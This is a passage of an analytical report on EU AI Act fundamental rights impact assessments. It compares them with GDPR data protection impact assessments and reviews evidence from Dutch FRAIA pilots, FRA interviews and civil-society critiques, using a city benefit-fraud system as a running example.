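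The city should also carry the individual ratings and the reasons for them into the justification, but not the overall impact. Overall impact combines severity with likelihood, so it can make a grave interference with a few people look moderate.

Even two well-designed steps cannot settle whether an aim justifies an interference, because the importance of the aim and the severity of the interference have no common unit. Two officials could agree on every rating for the fraud system and still disagree about whether to use it. Keeping the steps separate cannot resolve that disagreement, but it makes it harder for either official to prevail by quietly changing a rating.

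## Is a separate FRIA needed where a DPIA exists?

A deployer covered by Article 27 of the AI Act needs a FRIA even if it already has a good DPIA, though it can reuse much of the DPIA's text. If Article 27 does not apply, a broad DPIA can cover most of what a FRIA would. The GDPR allows a controller to assess every right its system affects and everyone who might be harmed, but does not require an assessment that broad.

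### The claim that FRIAs duplicate DPIAs

During the negotiations on the AI Act, opponents of the FRIA called it redundant. Their best argument was that Article 35 of the GDPR already requires an assessment of risks to people's "rights and freedoms". On that reading, a city that has examined in its DPIA whether its fraud detection system discriminates, delays benefits or leaves people unable to contest a flag would only repeat its findings in a FRIA.

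Pandit and Rintamäki (2024), in *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA*, consider the DPIA broader than the FRIA because "rights and freedoms" includes rights that are not fundamental, such as those the GDPR creates. The two duties also tend to apply to the same systems. Pandit and Rintamäki cite *High Risk Categorisations in GDPR vs AI Act* (Rintamäki, Golpayegani and colleagues, 2024), which found that 22 of the 25 conditions in Annex III that make a system high-risk also make a DPIA necessary, and that the other three may do so depending on the circumstances.

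That is good evidence that a DPIA will usually exist, but it doesn't show what the DPIA contains, which is what the dispute is mostly about.

### AWO's legal opinion

*Ensuring consideration of fundamental rights in the EU AI Act* (Lawrence-Archer, 2023), an opinion from the law firm AWO in August 2023, is the most detailed reply to the redundancy argument. The opinion defines the aim of a FRIA as getting deployers to assess all risks to fundamental rights before they use a system in a specific setting, and then to plan how to mitigate those risks or not use the system. It considers whether the GDPR or other parts of the draft AI Act already required this.

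Lawrence-Archer concluded that existing law did not achieve this, for four reasons:

1. A DPIA is only compulsory if someone processes personal data.
2. "High risk" has a different meaning in each law, so a high-risk AI system might not need a DPIA.
3. In practice, DPIAs probably concentrate on data security and confidentiality.
4. The GDPR does not require controllers to publish their DPIAs, involves the authority only in some cases, and does not itself forbid a controller to go ahead when it cannot mitigate a high risk.

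Lawrence-Archer also rejected two arguments that opponents based on the draft Act. The first was that the Act would require providers to manage risks, but a provider cannot foresee every use. Software that estimates people's problem-solving skills hardly affects anyone's rights if it sets the starting level in an online game, but it affects them a great deal if it sorts applicants for government jobs. The second was that the Act would require companies to report serious incidents. Such reports help with later systems, but they come too late for the people already harmed.

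The opinion accepts that the two assessments overlap, and proposes that organisations carry them out together.

Lawrence-Archer's test slightly favours the FRIA because its aim comes from the wording of the European Parliament's draft article on FRIAs. That draft was always likely to meet the aim better than a law written for another purpose. Each of the reasons still needs to be assessed separately, and several are now weaker because the Parliament's draft was much stronger than the Article 27 that became law.

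| Advantage of the FRIA in the 2023 draft | Article 27 as enacted |
|---|---|
| Covers systems that process no personal data | Still true, but few such systems seem to have a listed use |
| Applies to nearly every deployer of a high-risk system | Applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain banks and insurers |
| Refers explicitly to fundamental rights | Still true |
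| Deployers, except small and medium-sized companies, involve the people affected | No such duty |
| The authority hears about FRIAs routinely | Still true |
| Public authorities and the largest online platforms publish a summary | Public authorities only |
| The deployer must not use the system if it cannot plan how to mitigate the risks | No such duty |

The final Act most weakens the argument about the two meanings of "high risk". One of the opinion's examples is a program that schedules job interviews. It would count as high-risk because it is used in recruitment, although setting appointment times endangers nobody's rights. Under the final Act, the provider could probably rely on the exemption for systems that pose no significant risk. The other example is a safety component in personal watercraft, but Article 27 does not apply to product safety components.

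Most mismatches are now cases where a DPIA is required but a FRIA is not. For example, a supermarket chain that ranks job applicants with AI will normally need only a DPIA, so it matters a good deal to applicants whether the chain reads "rights and freedoms" broadly.

### Systems that process no personal data

Lawrence-Archer gives four examples of AI systems that could harm people without processing their data:

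- A navigation app sends drivers through quiet residential streets. The residents get more pollution and a higher risk of accidents.
- A police force uses anonymous crime statistics to decide where to send patrols. The system sends more of them to areas with many past drug convictions, where more ethnic minority residents live, and so repeats earlier over-policing.
- A railway raises fares at busy times, using only total passenger numbers. People who live far from work and cannot work from home pay more.
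- A border agency predicts where unseaworthy boats will appear, using the routes of boats it has intercepted before. If it accepts too many missed boats, people may drown.

These examples show convincingly that a DPIA can miss serious harm, but they are weaker support for Article 27, because none of the four systems clearly has a use listed in Annex III. Navigation and rail fares do not seem to be covered. The entries on policing and border control mostly concern systems that assess or identify people, whereas the police and border systems here make predictions about places and boats. The police force and the border agency might therefore have to make neither a DPIA nor an Article 27 FRIA. Any assessment would then be voluntary, for example with the Dutch FRAIA, which covers algorithms in general.

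### People who are not data subjects

The navigation example also shows a second, probably more common problem. The app processes its users' locations, so the company may well need a DPIA. But the residents are not its users, and it holds no data about them. The company's DPIA could therefore describe every risk to drivers correctly and still omit the effects of the rerouted traffic on residents.

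A high risk to any "natural persons" triggers the DPIA, but the required risk analysis covers only data subjects. The controller may always go further. For the city's fraud system, the difference between what it may cover and what it must cover looks roughly like this:

| Matter | Does the GDPR compel the city to assess it in the DPIA? |
|---|---|
| Security and lawful use of recipients' records | Yes |
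| Higher error rates for recipients from a minority | Probably, as a risk to their rights and freedoms |
| Rent that a wrongly flagged recipient cannot pay | Probably, for the same reason |
| Hardship for a recipient's child who does not appear in any record | Not as a risk, though the city's measures must take account of "other persons concerned" |
| Extra checks in a district chosen with anonymous statistics alone | No, unless the checks themselves involve personal data |

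A DPIA should probably cover fundamental rights beyond data protection and privacy, but this is uncertain because the Article 29 Working Party wrote only that "rights and freedoms" may include other rights. Lawrence-Archer thinks there is a good argument that a DPIA should cover fundamental rights in general, and notes that scholars differ in emphasis. Janssen argued in 2020 that the DPIA rules require controllers to consider those rights, while Mantelero wrote in a 2022 book that data protection rules still focus on informed consent and on limiting the purposes and uses of data.

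The wording favours the broader reading, but a controller that prefers the narrow one has faced little legal risk. Lawrence-Archer found that enforcement and litigation rarely concerned the content of a DPIA, as opposed to whether the controller had carried one out.

### Two meanings of "rights"

Official guidance encouraged the narrow reading. Lawrence-Archer looked at three examples. The French authority explained risk through events such as a bribed employee gaining access to customer files. A Dutch government page described the DPIA as a way to prevent or limit privacy breaches. The Irish authority listed risks such as improper disclosure and keeping data too long, but not discrimination by algorithms.

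Lawrence-Archer acknowledges that three examples are not a survey. The claim that controllers do not commonly assess all fundamental rights came from the client's instructions, and Lawrence-Archer concedes in the opinion that nobody could prove it conclusively while most DPIAs remain unpublished.

Guidance has improved since then, but the EDPB's 2026 draft template still uses "rights" in a narrower sense in places. Its table of measures supporting data subjects' rights covers information, access, portability, correction, erasure, objection, restriction and automated decisions, all of which are rights under the GDPR. The combined template from DPD en xarxa has a similar list in its chapter on "controls to safeguard people's rights".

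A privacy officer could complete either list carefully and wrongly believe that the organisation had dealt with people's rights. For example, if a city stops a woman's benefit, being able to obtain a copy of her file does not replace the lost income.

### What a FRIA can reuse

Pandit and Rintamäki treat the overlap as an information management problem. They list what an organisation needs to know for each assessment and look for matches, so that software could carry answers from one to the other. Their DPIA list has 18 items, including the purposes and locations of the processing. For the FRIA, they identify six groups of information: the system's intended purpose, the parties and people involved, the data, how the deployer will run the system, its origins, and its expected operation.

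The comparison can be condensed as follows:

| Part of the assessment | Largely reusable from the DPIA | Additional information for the FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Purposes, personal data, people, scale, location, profiling, data quality | Non-personal data, training and testing, user interface, planned changes to the system |
| Necessity and proportionality | Reasons for processing personal data | Reasons for using the AI system |
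| Risks | Likelihood and severity of risks to data subjects | Harm to the fundamental rights of anyone affected |
| Measures | Technical and organisational safeguards for data | Human oversight, governance and complaints |

The legal basis for processing personal data belongs only in the DPIA. The FRIA can also provide information for the DPIA. For example, if the provider trained the system on personal data, the FRIA's description of that training may be useful in the DPIA.

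The list for the FRIA is more demanding than Article 27. Pandit and Rintamäki fill gaps in the article with information from other parts of the Act, including technical documentation that providers prepare mainly for authorities and that a city may never see. They also read a test of necessity and proportionality into the FRIA, reasoning that the deployer has to describe its use in line with the system's intended purpose. Applying that test is sensible advice for a city, but describing a purpose is different from justifying it, and they acknowledge that the Act does not use the two terms directly.

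According to Pandit and Rintamäki, an organisation can finish the DPIA first and draw on it for the FRIA, or work on both at once. Working on both at once seems better for a new system, because a city that has already approved its DPIA will be reluctant to reopen it when the FRIA reveals a problem. If a system already has a DPIA, the obvious choice is to start from it.

### Pandit and Rintamäki's five steps

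They divide the FRIA into five steps, and software could help with each:

1. Determine whether a FRIA is necessary. The organisation enters its role, the system's use and any exemptions, and receives a yes or no.
2. Reuse a DPIA, if there is one. The software imports the relevant answers, or a person copies them.
3. Gather information. The organisation adds what is missing, then identifies risks, their sources, their consequences and possible measures.
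4. Produce the outputs. It works out which fundamental rights the consequences affect, and how.
5. Notify the authority.

Step 3 includes two points that a DPIA can easily miss. The organisation considers people the system may exclude as well as those whose data it processes, and it records how much control it has over the system. For instance, a city that cannot change the software's settings needs to find out whether the provider has already dealt with a risk.

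Pandit and Rintamäki illustrate step 4 with an automated passport gate that fails to recognise some travellers because of racial or other biological characteristics. The immediate consequences are exclusion, delay and perhaps distress. The organisation then connects these to the right to non-discrimination and freedom of movement. Suitable measures would be to have an officer check passports by hand and to test which travellers the gate fails to recognise. A security team writing a DPIA might record the same fault only as a problem of accuracy or availability.

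For each right, the assessor chooses one or more labels: violated, prevented, limited, denied, unfulfilled or obstructed. The labels could help staff describe an effect precisely, but "violated" requires a legal judgement that "limited" does not. Staff can observe that the gate limits a right, but they can call this a violation only after considering whether the limitation is justified, and the five steps have no separate stage for this.

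### The Catalan combined template

DPD en xarxa has combined both assessments in one 64-page form. APDCAT, which runs the network, wanted to reduce the burden on organisations while guaranteeing people's rights as fully as possible.

The organisation begins with a description, used for both assessments, of the personal data, the processing operations, the AI system and the parties involved. It also answers early questions about how far the system has progressed from research to deployment and whether it could affect the fundamental rights of "the individuals concerned or third parties", which includes people who are not data subjects.

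The organisation next tests separately whether it needs a DPIA and whether it needs a FRIA. Separate tests are sensible because a bank may need both assessments for credit scoring but only a DPIA for recruitment. The organisation then completes whichever assessments apply.

The DPIA is much longer than the FRIA. It runs from page 20 to page 59, with about 18 of those 40 pages on data security, and the FRIA follows in the last five pages. Length is a rough measure, since security controls need long lists and the organisation can use the same short risk matrix for every right. A shorter form may even produce better answers. But the order means that staff reach the questions on discrimination and access to benefits after dozens of pages on data, when they are likely to be tired and to feel nearly finished.

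The form also places the estimate of residual risk for data security at the end of the DPIA half, before the FRIA begins. A manager who sees "low" on page 59 could easily mistake it for the whole project's result.

### An integrated framework with 217 questions

An integrated framework published in 2025 joins the assessments more closely. It is a spreadsheet with 71 questions for the DPIA, adapted from the French authority's tool, and 146 for the FRIA, adapted from the Dutch FRAIA and a Canadian government questionnaire. A third part records which answers help with which questions. For example, the answer about who is responsible for the data helps answer the FRIA question about who is responsible for the system.

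Each question is also marked with who should answer it. The deployer answers all 71 questions in the DPIA part, while the provider answers many FRIA questions about training data, accuracy and bias. A city buying software can therefore send the supplier a list of questions instead of guessing the answers.

Most of the links run from the FRIA to the DPIA, although the AI Act envisages reusing the DPIA in the FRIA. The seven questions on fundamental rights, which follow Part 4 of the FRAIA, all link to the same DPIA question about the main impact on data subjects. A city could examine equal treatment, social security and legal remedies separately, then reduce the results to one answer about people whose data it holds. It would do better to keep the seven full answers and refer to them in the DPIA.

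The DPIA part has five questions under the heading of proportionality and necessity, covering clear purposes, the legal basis, data minimisation, accuracy and storage. The comparison with other ways of achieving the goal is in the FRIA part, so completing only the DPIA part would not require a city to make that comparison.

The framework's creators applied it to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. They concluded that it would have identified the critical problems in advance. That is plausible, since the framework includes questions about bias, appeals and human oversight. But they chose the relevant questions knowing what had gone wrong, and officials who wanted the system might have answered them differently.

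### What to copy, extend and write anew

For the city's fraud system, the work could be divided like this:

| Content | What to do with the DPIA text |
|---|---|
| Data sources, recipients and retention periods | Copy it or refer to it |
| Period and frequency of use | Copy it only if it concerns the system, since the city may keep data for longer than it uses the software |
| Purpose and procedure | Extend it to cover what investigators do with a flag |
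| People affected | Extend it to partners, children and others outside the records |
| Errors | Extend it from inaccurate data to lost income and unequal treatment |
| Human oversight | Extend it with the provider's instructions and the investigators' actual powers |
| Necessity and proportionality | Extend it to the whole system, although Article 27 does not require this |
| Effects on each right beyond data protection | Write it anew, unless the DPIA was unusually broad |
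| Complaints and response to harm | Write it anew, unless the DPIA already contains a plan |
| Legal basis for processing personal data | Leave it in the DPIA |

The amended Article 27 lets the city choose between copying material from the DPIA into the FRIA and cross-referencing it. A cross-reference leaves only one version to update, but the market surveillance authority receives the FRIA and may not have the DPIA. Copied text is easier for the authority to read, but it can become outdated if, for example, the city later halves its retention period and changes only the DPIA. Copying seems preferable for short facts that matter to the risk analysis, while a reference to a dated version of the DPIA would usually be enough for long lists of security controls.

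Copying a conclusion from a DPIA into a FRIA is riskier than copying a fact. "The processing is proportionate" may have been a fair conclusion about combining tax and benefit records, but in a FRIA it looks like a conclusion about the whole fraud system, including the decision to stop someone's payments.

### When the controller and the deployer differ

So far the city has been both controller and deployer, which is the usual case. Lawrence-Archer calls the two roles "generally analogous". Different organisations can still hold them, because the two laws follow different regulatory logics, as Fazlioglu (2026) points out in *EU AI Act*. The AI Act assigns duties according to each organisation's place in the product's supply chain, while the GDPR assigns them according to who makes the decisions about the data.

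Suppose a national agency decides which records to combine, runs the matching and keeps the data, while the city's investigators use the scoring system under the city's authority. The agency would be a controller and would carry out the DPIA. The city would be the deployer and would carry out the FRIA, though it would probably also be a controller for the files its investigators open.

The agency's DPIA could save the city a lot of work, but the GDPR gives the city no general right to a copy, so the city should agree on access in the contract or cooperation agreement. It must also check the DPIA against its own practice. For example, the agency may have assumed that an official reviews every flag within a week, while the city has a three-month backlog.

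Article 27 refers to obligations already met through a DPIA, but does not expressly require the deployer to have carried out that DPIA itself. The city can therefore argue that it may refer to the agency's DPIA. Doing so would not shift responsibility for the city's FRIA to the agency, because Article 27 places that duty on the deployer.

Joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact may clarify such cases. The EDPB and EDPS announced that the EDPB and the European Commission were preparing them, and the conference slides *AI Act and GDPR Interplay* list DPIAs, FRIAs and responsibility in the supply chain among the topics. In June 2026, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported that the final version could be published by the end of the year, but no draft appears to have been published by early December.

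### The provider's information

Whoever writes the assessments, some of the facts must come from the provider. The AI Act requires deployers to use the provider's instructions when they carry out a DPIA, and to take the same information into account when they identify risks in a FRIA. The instructions should cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known limitations and foreseeable risks, and the measures for human oversight.

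The city can therefore send the provider one set of questions and use the answers in both assessments. If the provider reports a false-positive rate of 5%, the city can enter it in the DPIA under accuracy. For the FRIA, it also needs the rates for different groups, the data used to measure them, and an indication of whether the people in that data resemble the city's own recipients. Figures from a country with different names and registers may be of little use.

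The provider's answers are not enough to complete the FRIA. Lawrence-Archer gives the example of software that plans efficient routes. On a farm with a few skilled workers it hardly affects anyone's rights, but in a self-driving ambulance it may determine who gets help first. In both cases, the provider can report how often the software chooses a slow route, but only the ambulance service knows how many patients are waiting and whether a person can override the choice.

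### Saving effort without losing sight of other rights

Combining the assessments saves work on the description, since the city has to explain only once where its data come from. It also makes two teams less likely to give the authorities contradictory accounts, and helps them notice problems that belong in both assessments, such as the mismatched foreign names.

Combining the assessments saves less work on the judgements. Judging whether investigators have secure passwords takes different evidence and expertise from judging whether the system treats a minority fairly. In an application for an international award, the Catalan Data Protection Authority (2025) stressed that teams need people who know about AI, fundamental rights and risk management. A combined form can make such a mixed team less likely if the organisation simply gives the form to the privacy team, which already has the DPIA.

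The risk of crowding out other rights therefore depends less on the number of documents than on who completes them and in what order. The city could start with the shared description, then have someone outside the privacy team identify the rights at stake before anyone fills in the security tables. That person should also write and separately sign the rights analysis. One file can then meet both duties. If nobody outside the privacy team can do this work, a second document from that team is unlikely to be much better than the first.

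## What has happened when organisations used these assessments?

Dutch officials who tried the FRAIA mostly said it improved their discussions, but the evaluators did not measure whether the algorithms then did less harm. In a wider study, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) found that none of the AI providers and deployers it interviewed assessed fundamental rights in a structured way.

Neither the Dutch pilots nor FRA's study evaluated the four-step model. FRA cites Janssen and colleagues' article and a Catalan guide with use cases, but only as guidance, and reports no results from organisations that used them. The FRAIA is the nearest substitute for the four-step model because its Part 4 covers the same material as steps 2 to 4.

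### The Dutch pilots

In 2023 the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations commissioned Utrecht University and Rijks ICT Gilde, a group of technology specialists within the ministry, to guide public bodies through the FRAIA. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) lists fifteen pilots, eight of them in municipalities. The other participants included the tax administration, the Education Inspectorate, two provinces and the Marechaussee, a police force with military status. One pilot, on generative AI, was unfinished when the evaluation appeared.

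The organisers struggled to find participants for the pilots, first when they invited only municipalities and again when they included other public bodies. Some organisations didn't know about the FRAIA, while others lacked a suitable algorithm, internal support or staff. However, according to webinar slides from July 2024 on the site of the Council of Europe (2024), more than 20 Dutch government organisations were using the FRAIA as a standard for high- and medium-risk algorithms. That figure doesn't show how thoroughly they carry out the assessments.

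The standard format took five hours, plus half an hour each for an intake interview and an evaluation:

| Session | Length | Utrecht University | Rijks ICT Gilde |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 hours | Purpose; data | Purpose |
| Second | 2 hours | Algorithm; use of the output | Data; algorithm; use of the output |
| Third | 1 hour | Fundamental rights | Fundamental rights |

Teams therefore worked on fundamental rights in the last hour. A team that answered all seven questions in Part 4 for three rights would have had less than three minutes per answer. Participants often found this part complicated, so the supervisors sometimes prepared it in advance to make sure the group identified the correct rights. That probably improved the answers, but it makes it harder to know how a team would have done without this help.

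Five hours was ample for many of the cases but too short for several others. When time ran out, teams wrote down actions to take later. The organisers disagreed about how much the lack of time mattered. Rijks ICT Gilde noted that teams could often discuss topics like data quality only in the abstract, whereas Utrecht University thought organisations should investigate further themselves. Rijks ICT Gilde had told applicants in its intake form that they would not complete a full, in-depth FRAIA during the pilot. Five hours is therefore a reasonable estimate for an introduction, but not for a thorough assessment.

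Most teams spread the sessions over three days. Straatman and colleagues recommend leaving one or two weeks between sessions, partly because people can get emotional and need time to calm down. Groups ranged from three to twenty people, and the recommended size is four to eight. In the larger groups, a few people did most of the talking, and one participant did not know why they had to attend. Some organisations sent only the staff who could answer the questions, which left nobody to challenge the answers.

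### Where the teams got stuck

Some organisations got stuck before the first session because they could not tell whether their technology was an algorithm or whether it affected a fundamental right. All the participating organisations saw a need for a quick scan to decide when a full FRAIA is worthwhile. One suggested starting with Part 4 and skipping the rest if no right was affected. Straatman and colleagues reject this because the parts depend on each other. They are probably right, since a team that has not described how officials will use a score can hardly judge how the score affects people. Asking whether an algorithm affects a right would also be a poor filter, because any algorithm that processes personal data interferes with at least one. A scan would have to check for signs of serious interference instead.

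Others had not decided what the assessment was for. They did not know who had ordered it, who would receive it, or whether it would inform a decision to go ahead. One participant found that describing the algorithm's purpose took a long time but made the remaining questions easier to answer, which supports putting purpose first, as the four-step model does.

Teams also had trouble judging when an answer was good enough, because the FRAIA gives no guidelines for this. After the pilots, some organisations expected to manage on their own, while others still wanted outside help, including with judging how severely an algorithm affects a right. Malgieri and Santos consider this judgement too vague in existing methods, so more practice with the form may not solve the problem.

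The vast majority of organisations found doing both a FRAIA and a DPIA redundant because many questions overlap. Straatman and colleagues recommend integrating the two. They do not specify which questions participants had in mind, so the finding is good evidence of duplicated paperwork, but only weakly suggests that the DPIAs had already covered discrimination or access to a remedy.

### Limits of the pilot evidence

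The evaluation of the pilots is not an independent test of the FRAIA. Utrecht University developed the tool, supervised eight of the pilots, helped to write the evaluation and offers a course for FRAIA trainers. One aim of the pilots was also to promote the tool. This does not make the findings wrong, and the evaluation includes plenty of criticism.

Straatman and colleagues acknowledge that the participants were volunteers, which may have skewed the feedback in the FRAIA's favour. They also think volunteers were less likely to bring a very risky or controversial algorithm. The evaluators relied on observations from the sessions and a standard questionnaire afterwards. In principle, Utrecht University did not have access to the completed assessments, so it could report that participants valued the discussion, but not whether they had, for example, rated a serious interference as medium.

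Muis, Straatman and Kamphorst (2025), in *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector*, also discuss fifteen assessments. These appear to be the same pilots rather than fifteen more, because Data School (2025), the Utrecht University institute where the three work, states that it facilitated the pilots with Rijks ICT Gilde. The article offers recommendations for practitioners and calls for an informal community where FRAIA users can share advice, which many pilot participants also wanted.

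Another documented use involved a system much less like a typical high-risk one. *Lessons Learned in Performing a Trustworthy AI and Fundamental Rights Assessment* (2024) describes combining the FRAIA with an assessment of trustworthy AI for a system that maps heathland from satellite images. The case shows that assessors can combine the FRAIA with another method, but they could learn little from such a system about whether the FRAIA protects people from harms such as losing a benefit.

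### What organisations did without a structured FRIA

*Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (FRA, 2025) is a useful comparison because the organisations studied mostly had no procedure like the FRAIA. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, FRA conducted 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Eleven were with providers, ten with deployers, five with people from organisations that were both, and twelve with experts. The interviews covered eleven main uses of AI, most of them likely to be high-risk under the AI Act. The sample is too small to represent the field, and because FRA promised anonymity, outsiders cannot check the descriptions against the systems.

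Existing assessments concentrated on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. Providers and deployers often thought about discrimination as well, but mostly overlooked the rights specific to their own area:

| Area | Interviews | Example of a system | Rights that providers and deployers raised | A relevant right that they did not raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum | 10 | Identifies an applicant's origin from speech | Non-discrimination, data protection, effective remedy | Liberty |
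| Education | 6 | Assesses children's reading | Non-discrimination, privacy, rights of the child | Education |
| Employment | 7 | Ranks job applicants | Mainly non-discrimination | Freedom to choose an occupation |
| Law enforcement | 6 | Estimates whether a report of theft is false | Non-discrimination, by one deployer | Presumption of innocence |
| Public benefits | 9 | Helps to assess social insurance claims | Non-discrimination, privacy and data protection | Social security |

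The last column makes practice look slightly worse than it was, because some people recognised a harm without naming the right involved. One education provider contrasted a wrong pizza order, which is annoying, with a wrong reading score, which matters a great deal for a child. A provider in public benefits mentioned loss of income. These organisations might do a reasonable risk assessment if someone helped them connect the harm to a right.

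Prompting sometimes helped providers recognise risks they had missed. The provider of a dialect recognition tool first saw no risk to the right to asylum, then acknowledged that the tool's evidence could influence the asylum decision. An expert warned that if the tool fails to recognise a dialect, officials will presume that the applicant is lying. A list of rights for each sector would probably have helped the provider recognise the risk sooner.

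### Data protection as the entry test

Some organisations considered other risks only if they thought their system processed personal data. According to one expert, the deployer of the system for detecting false police reports made no assessment because it believed that the system did not process personal data. Another expert thought that the system did process such data. Someone else told FRA that their system was not high-risk because it processed no personal data, although the AI Act's definition of high-risk does not depend on whether a system does so.

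These cases support Lawrence-Archer's 2023 argument that the DPIA leaves a gap, and they include an example from a field that Annex III covers. They do not show what a typical DPIA contains, because FRA relied on interviews and did not review a sample of completed DPIAs.

At the time of FRA's 2020 report, most organisations thought mainly of privacy and data protection when they considered fundamental rights. By 2024 they were also more aware of discrimination, but this did not necessarily lead to better assessments or safeguards. One provider had not developed internal guidelines on fundamental rights because too few customers asked about them. The Article 27 duty could change that if it leads public bodies to ask their suppliers about these rights.

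### Self-assessment and safeguards

People who worked with the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk. One interviewee thought a system was not high-risk because its safeguards had ruled out any danger. This reasoning assumes that the safeguards work, which an assessment should test.

The case of a system that predicts prisoners' behaviour shows why outside review matters. The deployer told FRA that two audits had found no bias in the system's variables. An expert said the system appeared to assign systematically higher risks to Roma prisoners. Both could be right, because an audit of individual variables can miss a pattern in the results. FRA does not settle the matter, but an organisation that consulted only the deployer would not hear about the expert's concern.

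The safeguards organisations described varied widely. Some removed personal data or tested for bias, and many relied on human oversight. One interviewee admitted that a public benefits official might just press a button to accept the system's suggestion. FRA's list of safeguards also includes making clear to staff that they have the final responsibility, which helps establish who is to blame for a mistake but does little to help staff notice it.

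A recruitment provider also warned that removing bias on one ground, such as gender, can have unknown effects on others. A deployer in the same field had learned to choose a measure of bias that non-technical colleagues could understand, while knowing that ten other measures could give ten different results. In most cases, FRA could not tell why an organisation had chosen a safeguard or whether anyone had tested it. In its press release, FRA (2025) describes approaches to mitigation as "fragmented and their effectiveness unproven".

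FRA's response includes its own four-step outline: describe the system, identify the people affected, assess and mitigate the effects on their rights, and make a final judgement on necessity and proportionality. Justification comes after mitigation, unlike in the model of Janssen and colleagues. FRA offers the outline as a starting point and does not report a trial of it.

### The charge that assessments become checklists

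CECU fears that FRIAs will feed a "tick box culture" in which deployers complete a form without protecting anyone. Its 2025 report, prepared with IA Ciudadana, a coalition of 17 organisations, draws on a literature review and eight interviews with ten academics, officials, campaigners and other experts. The research ended in June 2025, before any deployer had to comply with Article 27, so the concern is an informed prediction rather than a finding about assessments completed under it.

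The Dutch pilots give the prediction some support. Straatman and colleagues saw a risk that teams would simply write what the form seemed to require, especially where an organisation makes the FRAIA a condition for using an algorithm, but they do not report how often this happened. They think that even a positive result does not mean the organisation should go ahead. A manager who needs a signature before launch could easily overlook this.

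There is pressure to use the FRAIA as proof of good conduct. Dutch members of parliament have called for the assessments to be compulsory and the results published, and some pilot participants wanted a shorter version that could serve as an accountability document. A shorter version would attract more users, but cutting the explanations and discussion would also make it easier to complete without thinking.

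CECU wants deployers to discuss the specific situation rather than rely only on a closed questionnaire, but several of FRA's interviewees asked for checklists or templates because they were afraid of overlooking something. Both requests are reasonable. A school with a checklist is less likely to overlook the right to education, but ticking that right off doesn't show whether its reading test treats a child with dyslexia fairly.

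### Assessing after the decision

Almost all the organisations in the Dutch pilots brought an algorithm they had already developed or put into use. They used the FRAIA to check whether they had dealt with the risks adequately. This is useful for finding faults, but the pilots offer little evidence on whether a FRAIA can change an organisation's decision to build or buy an algorithm.

An external developer saw a possible "catch-22" in doing the assessment earlier. In a preliminary phase, many details may be too unclear for the team to answer the questions properly, but by the time they are clear, the developer has made many of the choices that the FRAIA is supposed to inform.

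The team can discuss the aim and the alternatives first and leave the error rates until it has test results. Straatman and colleagues recommend guidelines on timing and regular updates to the document. Two shorter rounds would fit this advice better than a single set of sessions near the launch.

### Who was missing

The people an algorithm affects hardly appear in the Dutch evidence. Straatman and colleagues list about 50 roles held by participants in the pilot sessions, including lawyers, data scientists, privacy officers and suppliers. "Citizen" is on the list, but the list leaves out duplicates, so it doesn't show how many citizens attended or in how many pilots. Some organisations questioned what a citizens' panel would add.

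Many affected people cannot object because they don't know about the system. Two deployers of a tool that searches for information on asylum seekers' countries of origin told FRA that applicants are not told about it. A deployer in education sends parents a letter describing the AI's analysis as "completely objective", which gives them little reason to question a result. Catalan prisons have used a procedure called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. The results inform decisions on leave and parole, but according to CECU the authorities did not tell prisoners about the assessment or its consequences.

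FRA also spoke to 18 members of the public, six each on education, recruitment and policing. A parent in Sweden doubted that a reading test could handle the regional dialects spoken in the family. Someone in Spain wanted the police to include an appeal link when they notify people of a decision on their report. Both comments would have been useful to a team planning its tests and complaints procedure.

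CECU says that participants should be able to influence the result, not just attend a session, and that the organisation should address their concerns and explain its decisions. Representatives of benefit claimants could reasonably feel used if the city consulted them only after signing the contract.

### Cost and expertise

Participation and good supervision cost money, as CECU acknowledges. As a rough minimum, the Dutch format would take four to eight participants a combined 20 to 40 hours in sessions, and two or three supervisors another 10 to 15. Preparation and follow-up take more time, and external developers may charge for theirs. The cost is modest for a system that scores 100,000 people, but more of a burden for a small municipality with several simple algorithms.

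The Dutch organisers suggest several ways to reduce that burden:

- Use the FRAIA only for high-risk algorithms, with a quick scan to identify them.
- Create a government-wide pool of trainers, so that small organisations don't have to train their own supervisors.
- Explore whether municipalities that use the same algorithm can share all or part of an assessment.
- Separate the questions from the manual. NL Digital Government, a Dutch government website, points out that about three quarters of the FRAIA document is explanation.

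It also advises that a supervisor must be objective but need not come from outside the organisation. Using an employee saves money, but an employee may find it harder to stay objective about a director's favourite project. In the pilots, the outside supervisors felt free to ask basic or critical questions about things the participants took for granted.

The pilot organisers stressed in an interview published by the Dutch government (2024) that the supervisor must recognise where a case needs more attention. For one algorithm that may be how staff use the results, and for another it may be security or accuracy. An expert at a company that assesses AI systems told FRA that the company takes a more standardised approach. It describes the system first, then excludes irrelevant questions from a simplified model that covers 50 fundamental rights. This is faster, but a mistake in the description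 can remove relevant questions, as with the Milan method's filters.

### Better discussion and less harm

The evidence that the FRAIA improves discussion is fairly consistent. Sceptical participants told the evaluators they were pleasantly surprised, and others valued hearing how colleagues had made decisions about the algorithm. External developers generally found the sessions instructive. In some cases, the team found no effect on a fundamental right, but the discussion revealed ethical problems so serious that the team had to review the case with the people responsible. One participant said the FRAIA had exposed issues the organisation needed to act on, including some outside the project.

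That is a benefit, but Straatman and colleagues do not describe any algorithm that an organisation changed or abandoned because of a FRAIA. They did not compare the pilots with similar projects without one, or return later to count errors and complaints. Some organisations may well have made changes after the evaluation ended.

In FRA's interviews, greater awareness of possible bias sometimes led to action and sometimes did not. A school that used the reading system realised that it might underrate children who speak another language at home. The school asked the provider to adjust the texts and to let teachers register pupils who were learning the language. In recruitment, a deployer measured bias by gender and age, but the results only raised awareness and did not lead to new measures or policies. These examples show that finding a problem is not enough unless someone has the authority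 and the will to fix it, but they cannot show what a FRIA achieves, because neither organisation had carried out a structured one.

Researchers would have to follow systems after launch to find out whether FRIAs prevent harm. For the city's fraud system, they could compare wrongful investigations, delayed payments and successful appeals before and after the city changed the system in response to a FRIA. Comparing the city with others that used the same software without a FRIA would give stronger evidence, though cities that choose to do a FRIA may also be more careful in other ways.

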